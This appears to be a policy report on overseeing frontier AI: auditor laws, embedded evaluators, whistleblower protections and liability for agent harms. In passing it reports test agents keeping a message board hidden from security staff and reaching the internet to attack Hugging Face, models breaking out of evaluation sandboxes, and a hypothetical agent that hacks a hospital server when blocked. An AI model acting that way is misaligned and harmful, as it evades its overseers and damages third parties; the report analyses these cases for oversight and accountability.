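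SB 813, as signed (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

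The idea goes back at least to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It proposed that governments license several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits. Competition between certifiers could produce better methods, but it could also produce the Gujarat problem if developers chose the most lenient certifier. Ball recognised this risk of a race to the bottom and included safeguards against it.

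California's SB 813 kept the licensing of auditors but dropped the reward for developers that are audited. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law is relevant but not decisive. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California Assembly committee, also provided for "advanced" safety standards well above the legal minimum. These would have been a start on judging adequacy, but the final law omits them. The law creates a list of qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use them, although its author, Jerry McNerney, is quoted in a California Senate press release as saying that it establishes independent evaluations of AI.

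AB 1405 regulates auditors more firmly. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public register may sell audits of compliance with state AI law from 1 January 2029. They may not audit systems they helped to build. This ban addresses a conflict of interest familiar from accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company, and it missed or tolerated the accounting that brought Enron down the next year.

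Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final act dropped this waiting period. That is a serious loss because developers can pay far more than audit firms, and an auditor who hopes to be hired later has a reason to go easy on the company during the audit.

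The most useful clause in AB 1405 may be the one that requires the auditor's report to list any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. A company can still restrict what the auditor sees, but the report has to mention it. But the act requires the auditor to give this report only to the company, not to the public.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature. Its witness told a committee that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits, according to Citizen Portal. The final act doesn't fully answer this objection, since it tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI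 audit". None of these state laws requires an audit before 2028.

### The European Code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice deals with capability evaluations. A company that has signed it should have qualified, independent outsiders test each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen list what those evaluators should receive, as far as the assessment requires it and security permits:

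- versions of the model with few safeguards, its written reasoning, and data on its internal activity;
- documents such as its standing instructions, information on its training data, and earlier test results;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help;
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended.

Four weeks is reasonable for running known tests but short for developing new ones. The Code is much more specific about access than the American laws, but the evaluators still work for the company that selected them. The exception also needs scrutiny, because developers often release models as improved versions of earlier ones, and an evaluator who never sees a model can't dispute the claim that it is similarly safe.

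Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who checks whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended and reports to a committee of its board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

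The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat reforms.

| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who re-checks the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Yes | Random assignment | Independent engineers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The developer | Nobody is required to |
| California, SB 813 | No | The developer | Nobody is required to |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with an exception | The developer | The European AI Office can seek access to run its own tests |
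| White House accord | No | The developer | Nobody is required to |
| ARI's plan | Yes | The developer and, later, also the government | Government examiners |

### Embedded evaluators

An auditor who visits once a year would have been at OpenAI between May and July only by chance. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training, follow a problem for weeks, and ask engineers what an odd log entry means.

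It is unclear how far either company has kept this promise. In October, METR and Redwood Research still had not verified the fixes OpenAI made after the summer's incidents, although an evaluator with a long-term role would have been well placed to do so.

"Employee-level" access is also ambiguous. Even the leaders of OpenAI's security response did not know about the agents' message board, so an evaluator with an average employee's access might not have known either. To be useful in a case like that, the evaluator would need to see security logs and unreleased models, and be free to question anyone. Independence would depend on other terms, such as who pays, whether the company can remove an evaluator it dislikes, and whether the evaluator can warn a government without the company's permission.

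ARI would model its government examiners on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest American banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision before the financial crisis. He found that examiners were often too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen it happen within three weeks of starting the job. Those examiners were paid by a public authority, not by the banks. So daily contact can weaken an inspector's independence even without a financial conflict of interest, which is a good reason to rotate the teams, as ARI proposes.

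### What investigators could learn about the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research had substantial access to what the agents did, and could hardly have written their long analysis of the attack without it. But OpenAI asked them to examine only one week, which left out the missed signs in May and the decision on 5 July to let the tests resume. They had no mandate to determine whether the people involved could reasonably have known better, and most of the lessons for management depend on that question.

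The scope of the invitation probably limited METR more than payment did. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A rule that lets the investigator set the scope would have helped, but a central fund would not. A duty like AB 1405's to list what the auditor did not assess would also have helped, because readers could then see where the company's own account was the only evidence.

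The UN's scientific panel looked at a longer period, including May, but it had no power to question witnesses under oath. Unlike METR and the panel, California's Attorney General can demand documents. If his complaint that OpenAI gave thin answers is fair, this power did not get him full access either, at least in the first months. But he can ask a court to enforce his demands, while an invited evaluator who gets a poor answer can only say so or leave.

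### When the test causes the accident

Outside testing can also create danger. In all four intrusions that Anthropic found in its test records, its models had reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside party. Models from Meta and Google also reached real companies during misconfigured outside tests.

The common problem arises in tests of hacking ability, which ask a model to break into something, normally a dummy target on an isolated network. If somebody leaves the network connected to the internet, the model may attack a real system while pursuing its task. The evaluator may assume that the developer is watching the model, and the developer may assume that the evaluator has sealed the environment. Anthropic found its cases only when it looked for them, which suggests that nobody was watching closely enough at the time.

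Anthropic's first search found three cases in about 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a million records would contain about 21 cases. The rate for hacking tests alone would be higher if many of the records came from harmless tests.

Giving auditors better access increases the security risk. The Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators models with few safeguards because those reveal the most about a model's abilities, but they are also the most dangerous to run in a poorly secured environment. A larger market for auditors would give more organizations access to these models. SB 813 requires California to consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a designated auditor, but a company can hire an auditor without that designation.

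Anthropic's halt to outside cyber evaluations in August was a sensible precaution, but it stopped outsiders from checking the abilities that had caused the trouble. Testing everything on the developer's own premises would let one security team watch both the model and the network, but the evaluator would depend on the developer for equipment as well as access. It also might not prevent leaks, since OpenAI's own test environment leaked in July. An easier improvement is to test the environment first by having agents try to break out of it, as OpenAI did in September. An outside evaluator could require the same check, by someone other than the people who built the environment, before loading a model that can hack.

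## When can an employee safely report a danger?

Staff who run a developer's test environments can see what happens in them, while outside evaluators can do so only if the developer invites them. A team inside OpenAI noticed the agents' messages and their route to the internet in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether employees in that position report a danger depends partly on what they think they would lose by doing so.

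Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for certain reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. Someone whose report falls outside the law's terms may have no protection, so a careful employee has to check six things before speaking.

- Who does the law cover? Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors and former staff.
- What may they report? It may have to be a breach of the law, or a serious danger may be enough.
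- Whom may they tell? Most laws allow a manager or a government body, and few allow a newspaper.
- How sure must they be? The usual test is a reasonable belief, so a sensible mistake doesn't forfeit protection.
- What may the employer not do? Laws always forbid dismissal, but may not mention withheld shares or a lost visa.
- What happens if the employer does it anyway? The employee may get the job back, lost pay or damages, and a few laws also pay rewards for useful information.

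### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. They may tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate about anything they have reasonable cause to believe violates a statute or regulation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. The law also protects someone who has reported nothing but whose employer believes they might, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*.

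But the employee needs a violation of the law to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, the model can give a would-be attacker extremely effective help with a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government. California also lets employees report unsafe working conditions, but according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice of workers' rights, this covers only the safety and health of employees.

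Federal law has a similar gap. Congress has tended to protect whistleblowers one industry at a time, as it did for nuclear energy in 1978, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has not yet done so for AI. Staff of a publicly traded company may be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says their report must involve fraud against investors or a breach of securities rules. A report about a leaky test network would qualify only if the company had misled its shareholders about it.

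This gap isn't hard to close in principle. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government workers, has for decades protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Illinois and New York have laws with similar wording for private employees.

### What SB 53 added in California

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, as long as the danger results from a catastrophic risk. It also protects an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 itself. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem, according to the text at FindLaw.

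The new protection applies only to "covered employees", defined in FindLaw's copy of the law as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. A court may have to decide which. Under either reading, contractors are not covered unless they can persuade a court that a long full-time contract makes them employees.

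Earlier drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that the legislature removed them in the first days of September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that companies feared for their trade secrets and that broader protection might be used unfairly. The text plainly covers a warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, although the newspaper says that the bill gives no protection before harm occurs.

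The threshold is still very high. A risk of 49 deaths would not count, as LawAI points out, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a human is also excluded, however large. New York's law covers serious danger to a single person.

If a developer does retaliate, the remedies are fairly strong. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief on reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and can keep the order in force during an appeal. In deciding, the judge must consider whether other employees would become too frightened to report. The official fine is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest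 developer that counts as "large".

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who used it every month and share reports each quarter with their directors and officers, except any who are accused. This schedule would have been slow in the summer of 2026. Someone who submitted a warning on 1 June would have received an update by about 1 July, but the directors might not have seen the warning until after the attack on Hugging Face. Staff may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who reports honestly and is then identified could therefore lack protection.

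### The European Union's directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is broader than either California section. It covers contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers, and it also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. Protecting relatives matters because both members of a couple often work for AI companies. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and if the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

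The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, including breaches that are very likely to happen. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A whistleblower can use an encrypted online tool that the European AI Office opened in November 2025, and can stay anonymous while answering the office's questions.

Reports still have to concern a breach, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a grave danger may therefore be breaking the law, which its staff could report. Under California's SB 53, ignoring such a danger can be a violation only if the company promised a precaution against it in its own safety plan. A vaguer plan is harder to enforce and also leaves employees with fewer violations they can safely report.

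The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. The whistleblower normally has to report to an authority first and wait three months, or up to six in some cases, for suitable action. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

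Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors, past and present, and would let them report to a manager, a regulator, the police, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
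- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. The bill offers no reward for information.

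LawAI judged that the bill filled the most important gap in existing law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also want it to pass but found flaws in the wording. The worst is probably the phrase about a failure to respond appropriately. No other federal whistleblower law contains it, and it makes the employee prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. A company could claim that any half-hearted meeting was an appropriate response.

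The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, although the main American rules for frontier developers are state laws. Nor does it protect most outside evaluators. Someone at an organisation like METR doesn't work for the developer, so the developer could retaliate, for example by cutting off access, without breaking this law. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Narrow coverage has caused problems before. Senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

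The bill has wide support but has not become law. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of it to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. A year later, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment and credits it with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

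In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending on 5 November. Its best chance now is to be attached to the defence bill, and Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still negotiating what to attach. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass, it will lapse in January and its sponsors will have to start again.

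### One engineer, three reports

Imagine an engineer at OpenAI's office in San Francisco who maintains the software that test agents use. In June 2026 she works out that the agents could use it to reach systems outside the company. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then writes to the government, and when that also fails, she goes to a newspaper.

| Law | Manager | Government | Newspaper |
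|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Protected if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law | The same | Not protected |
| California, section 1107.1 | Protected if she is a covered employee and reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | The same, for the Attorney General or a federal authority | Not protected |
| EU directive | Protected for a breach of EU law, if she works in the EU | The same, including the AI Office | Protected in limited cases |
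| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Doubtful for a first warning | Probably protected | Not protected |

Her difficulty under section 1102.5 is that nobody has done anything clearly illegal. Hacking laws generally punish intentional break-ins, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. Her best argument would be that the company is breaking its safety plan's promise to contain models in internal use. That would breach SB 53, and any employee may report such a breach.

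Section 1107.1 fits the danger better because its definition of catastrophic risk includes an autonomous cyberattack and a model that evades its developer's control. But she would have to be a covered employee and foresee a catastrophe as California defines it. The real attack did far less damage than that definition requires, though a court should judge her belief by what she knew in June, not by the outcome. She would still need a concrete reason to expect something far worse, for instance that the agents could reach a hospital's network.

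She could also pick the wrong office, such as California's Office of Emergency Services. Companies send their incident reports there, but section 1107.1 does not list it among the permitted recipients. She could report a breach of the law to it under section 1102.5, but a report about a lawful danger might not be protected.

The federal bill would spare her most of these problems, because a "substantial and specific" danger is a much lower bar than a catastrophe. But its odd wording would weaken her position when she first tells her manager, because it is hard to say that the company has failed to respond before it has had a chance to. Her position would improve once he had ignored her, which is the wrong way round for a law meant to encourage early warnings.

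The EU directive would probably not help an employee in California. A colleague in Dublin could use it today, but in June it would not cover breaches of the AI Act for another two months. The research model behind most of the attack was not on the market, so the Act's duties may not have applied to it anyway. The colleague might have had to rely on European network security rules instead.

If the engineer went to the newspaper, she would have little legal protection. She might argue that firing her violated public policy, under a judge-made rule that varies by state, but LawAI warns that even lawyers find it hard to predict how a court will apply it. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. She would have a good case under their proposal. It would be better for the public if she said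 that the tests were unsafe without describing the flaw, which an attacker could use until OpenAI repaired it.

### How insiders have fared

In the best-known attempt to silence AI staff, OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, when he left in 2024, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it. The terms covered even criticism based on facts already public.

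OpenAI apologised after the press reported the terms and promised to remove them from future contracts, though the law could not have forced it to. California now forbids frontier developers to use contracts that block protected disclosures, but the ban doesn't cover a promise not to criticise the company in public, because public criticism isn't a protected disclosure.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did little to protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff go public if that process failed. SB 53 meets part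 of the request for anonymous reporting, but not the request to let staff go public.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows how hard retaliation is to prove. The company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI says that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but doesn't settle which account is right, since an employer may discover real misconduct in the same month that someone complains. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation for 90 days after a protected report unless the employer proves otherwise. That would help in cases like this one if the employee's concerns counted as protected, but concerns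 about a risky product feature may well not have.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He did not need a whistleblower law to give this warning because it was about the direction of the whole industry. Unlike a report that a particular test network was leaking, it gave a regulator nothing specific to investigate.

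Equity is a weak point in all of these laws. Suppose a company fires a researcher who earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in unvested shares (the figures are invented). If she wins her case after a year, the federal bill gives her $600,000 in back pay plus interest. It is unclear whether she would also get the shares, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. The senior staff who know the most often have the most to lose. Foreign staff who are fired may also lose the right to stay in the country, and the bill does not mention visas.

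### Evidence from finance

There is no good study of whistleblowing at AI companies, but economists have studied who exposes corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, external auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, 7%.

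When an employee exposed a fraud and their name was known, 82% of the time they said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given different duties. The true share could be lower, because these are the employees' own claims and those who suffer may be more likely to become known. The study also can't count frauds that nobody exposed, including any that employees knew about but didn't report.

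Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health-care workers can often use this option because the government pays for a large part of American health care. In the study's sample, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many ways and supplied only a small part of the sample.

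Stronger evidence comes from the SEC's own programme, which since 2011 has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar ones under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud in the first group by 12% to 22%. This effect is useful because it includes frauds deterred by the risk of being reported.

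Companies can also benefit from internal reports. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed almost two million reports that staff had made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 American companies. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years. This is a correlation, and well-managed companies may simply be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that a large number of reports means a company is in trouble.

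Rewards would be awkward to copy for AI because they come out of fines, and a danger that breaks no law produces no fine. Even a breach of SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million, just short of the SEC's threshold for a reward. Three such violations could yield $900,000 at the highest rate, less than half of what Kokotajlo put at risk. In Europe the sums could be far too large. A reward of 10% to 30% of a $600 million fine under the AI Act would be $60 million to $180 million, enough to tempt someone to hold back evidence until a small problem became a big one. A fixed payment that covered lost equity would be more sensible, because it would remove the financial penalty for reporting without offering the chance of a huge payout.

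### Leaks, false alarms and trust

The most serious objection to broad protection is that frontier developers hold secrets worth keeping. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one employee who had access to them. A public report on a dangerous ability could also show other people how to reproduce it. These risks are a good reason to restrict who receives reports, but they do much less to justify California's limits on who may make them, because a contractor who writes confidentially to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee who does the same.

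California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them on, according to Counsel Stack. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law might therefore keep her job under SB 53 but still worry about a trade secrets claim. Congress could fix this with a short amendment extending the immunity to reports of serious dangers to public safety.

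Some reports will be false alarms, and some staff will use a safety complaint to fight an unrelated dispute. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. That many tips could overwhelm an AI office with a handful of staff. The office would need to set aside repeat complaints quickly and be able to ask anonymous complainants for more detail.

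Higher rewards don't seem to have made the problem of frivolous suits worse. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied the effects of appeals court rulings that changed how much people could expect to gain from suing under the False Claims Act. When expected gains rose, people filed more suits, and a larger share of suits ended in a settlement or had the government's backing. That share should have fallen if the extra suits had mostly been frivolous.

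Investigating a false alarm is also much cheaper than acting on one. Suppose that only one report in 50 reveals a serious flaw and that checking each report costs $10,000 in engineer time. The company then spends $500,000 for every serious flaw it finds, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The main danger is that an official will act before anyone has checked the report properly, as may have happened with Fable 5 in June.

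The effect of whistleblowing on trust inside a company is harder to measure. Managers who fear a whistleblower may tell fewer people about problems, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts. At OpenAI this could have made things worse, since the people who led the response on 5 July already knew too little about what other staff had seen. A safe way to report internally is the best answer, because most employees would rather get a problem fixed than go to the authorities. Requiring them to report internally first would be a mistake when the danger is imminent, and California rightly lets them choose.

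### Can anyone act on a report?

Protecting employees who report a danger does limited good if nobody acts on the report. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law. No federal authority has an established responsibility for such risks either. If the engineer's letter had reached Sacramento in June, it would most likely have led to a phone call to OpenAI. Even that might have helped, because a question from the Attorney General about agents reaching the internet would probably have gone to someone senior, who would have had to find out the answer.

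The European AI Office is better placed, since it can demand information, evaluate a model and seek to restrict it on the European market. But most staff at frontier developers work in the United States, where the directive is unlikely to protect them, and many of the models that worry them have not reached any market.

Insiders may be most valuable once an investigation has begun. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas poorly, and an employee who knew of an incident the company had not disclosed to the state could tell investigators which records to request. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, if they reasonably believe the information reveals a violation. An OpenAI employee who comes forward in December would have a stronger claim to that protection than the engineer would have had in June, because the Attorney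 General has now set out in a court filing which laws he thinks OpenAI broke, which makes it easier to show that the employee's belief is reasonable.

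## Who is liable when a frontier model causes harm?

Victims can sue without waiting for a regulator, an auditor or an insider to act. If an AI agent caused the harm, they may struggle to work out whom to sue, because several companies may have contributed to what it did.

In a hypothetical case, a debt collector wants to know which of a hospital's patients have paid their bills. He uses an agent sold by a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The hospital's website blocks the agent, so the agent exploits a flaw in the server and corrupts the patient records. Nobody told it to break in. The hospital cancels operations for a week and loses $40 million, of which $6 million is repair costs and $34 million is lost income. It sues the developer, the software company (the operator) and the debt collector (the user).

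### How liability works before anyone is hurt

A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. If its agent has a one-in-five chance each year of causing an accident that does $40 million of harm to hospitals, the average harm is $8 million a year. A control that stops the agent from running commands on servers it has no permission to use would cost $3 million a year and halve the risk, preventing $4 million of harm. A developer that pays for every such accident will add the control. But if hospitals win only half of their lawsuits, the control saves the developer just $2 million a year in damages, so the developer will leave it out. Rules about proof affect how often hospitals win, so they can matter as much as the size of the damages.

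The form of liability matters too, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Under negligence, a developer that has added the control has probably taken reasonable care, so victims bear the remaining $4 million of yearly harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that harm as well, and will withdraw the agent if it earns only $3 million a year. Withdrawing it is right if the agent does little good for anyone else, but a mistake if customers gain $5 million from it beyond what they pay.

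Senator Josh Hawley predicted at a September hearing that developers would pay more attention to how they train their models if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His prediction is plausible, but evidence from medicine is mixed. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that preventable harm to hospital patients rose after several states capped malpractice damages. A 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues concluded that most studies found no significant link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care.

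### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers applied these elements to AI agents at a discussion in Washington in October. Each element is difficult to apply in the hospital's case.

What counts as reasonable is uncertain because developers have few settled practices, but following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat owner whose boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that a weather warning could have saved. The hospital could similarly argue that the $3 million control cost little compared with the harm it could have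 prevented. It could also cite the safety plan that California requires large developers to publish as evidence of what the developer itself thought reasonable.

A defendant is usually liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen. Since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents this summer, it has become much harder for any developer to argue that nobody expected an agent doing a clerical task to hack a hospital.

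To prove causation, the hospital has to show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the accident. The best evidence is in the developer's and operator's logs. American courts can order companies to hand these over, but often only after the victim has defeated an early motion to dismiss.

If a criminal jailbreaks an AI agent to hold a hospital to ransom, the developer will argue that the crime caused the harm. Courts often accept this argument, though less readily when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear operators, who stay liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. LawAI told senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

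The last and least obvious obstacle is that most states do not let a victim recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The hospital's best argument is that corrupted records are damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If that argument fails, the hospital could prove that the developer was careless and still recover almost nothing.

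### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. The hospital would argue that the agent's design was defective. Many American courts would require it to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, and it would point to the same agent with the control added. This is close to proving negligence, although the argument is about the agent and not the company's behaviour.

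The hospital would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product rather than a service, and the rule on financial losses would still apply. Product liability also doesn't fit a model that the developer never sells, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Strict liability requires the least proof from the victim. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, where the victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm and that the harm is of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider factors such as whether the risk stays high despite reasonable care and whether the activity is common. No American court appears to have put AI development in this category, and an agent that checks unpaid bills seems much less dangerous than blasting.

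Some people want legislators to decide the question instead. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not use the defense that the model acted on its own. A single hospital's loss would probably be too small to count as catastrophic under the bill.

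### The hospital's claim against each defendant

The table shows how the hospital might fare under American law today.

| | Developer | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, if it left out a reasonable control | Possible, if it gave the agent too much freedom or did not monitor it | Weak, unless he had reason to expect a break-in |
| Product liability | Possible, if the model is a product with a defective design | Possible, as the seller of the finished agent | None, since he sold nothing |
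| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

All three will also argue that the hospital should have repaired its server. In most states a court can reduce the damages if the victim was careless.

None of them can escape liability by blaming the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by an American law firm, explains that the leading summary of agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot. But the firm's conclusion that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does" goes a little too far. A person whose tool causes an accident normally pays only if he was careless with it, whereas an employer pays for an employee's carelessness at work even when the employer did nothing wrong.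 The hospital might therefore do better if the court treated the agent like an employee.

A hacking victim with losses of at least $5,000 can also sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the act covers intentional access. The debt collector wanted only payment records, and the companies may not have known about the break-in until later. The act rules out claims for negligent software design.

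Daniel Gervais and John Nay have proposed a five-factor test for whether an AI agent's conduct was intentional. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. One factor is whether the system kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, as the hospital's agent did when the website refused it access. No court has to follow this test, and a finding of intent would still leave open which defendant should be liable.

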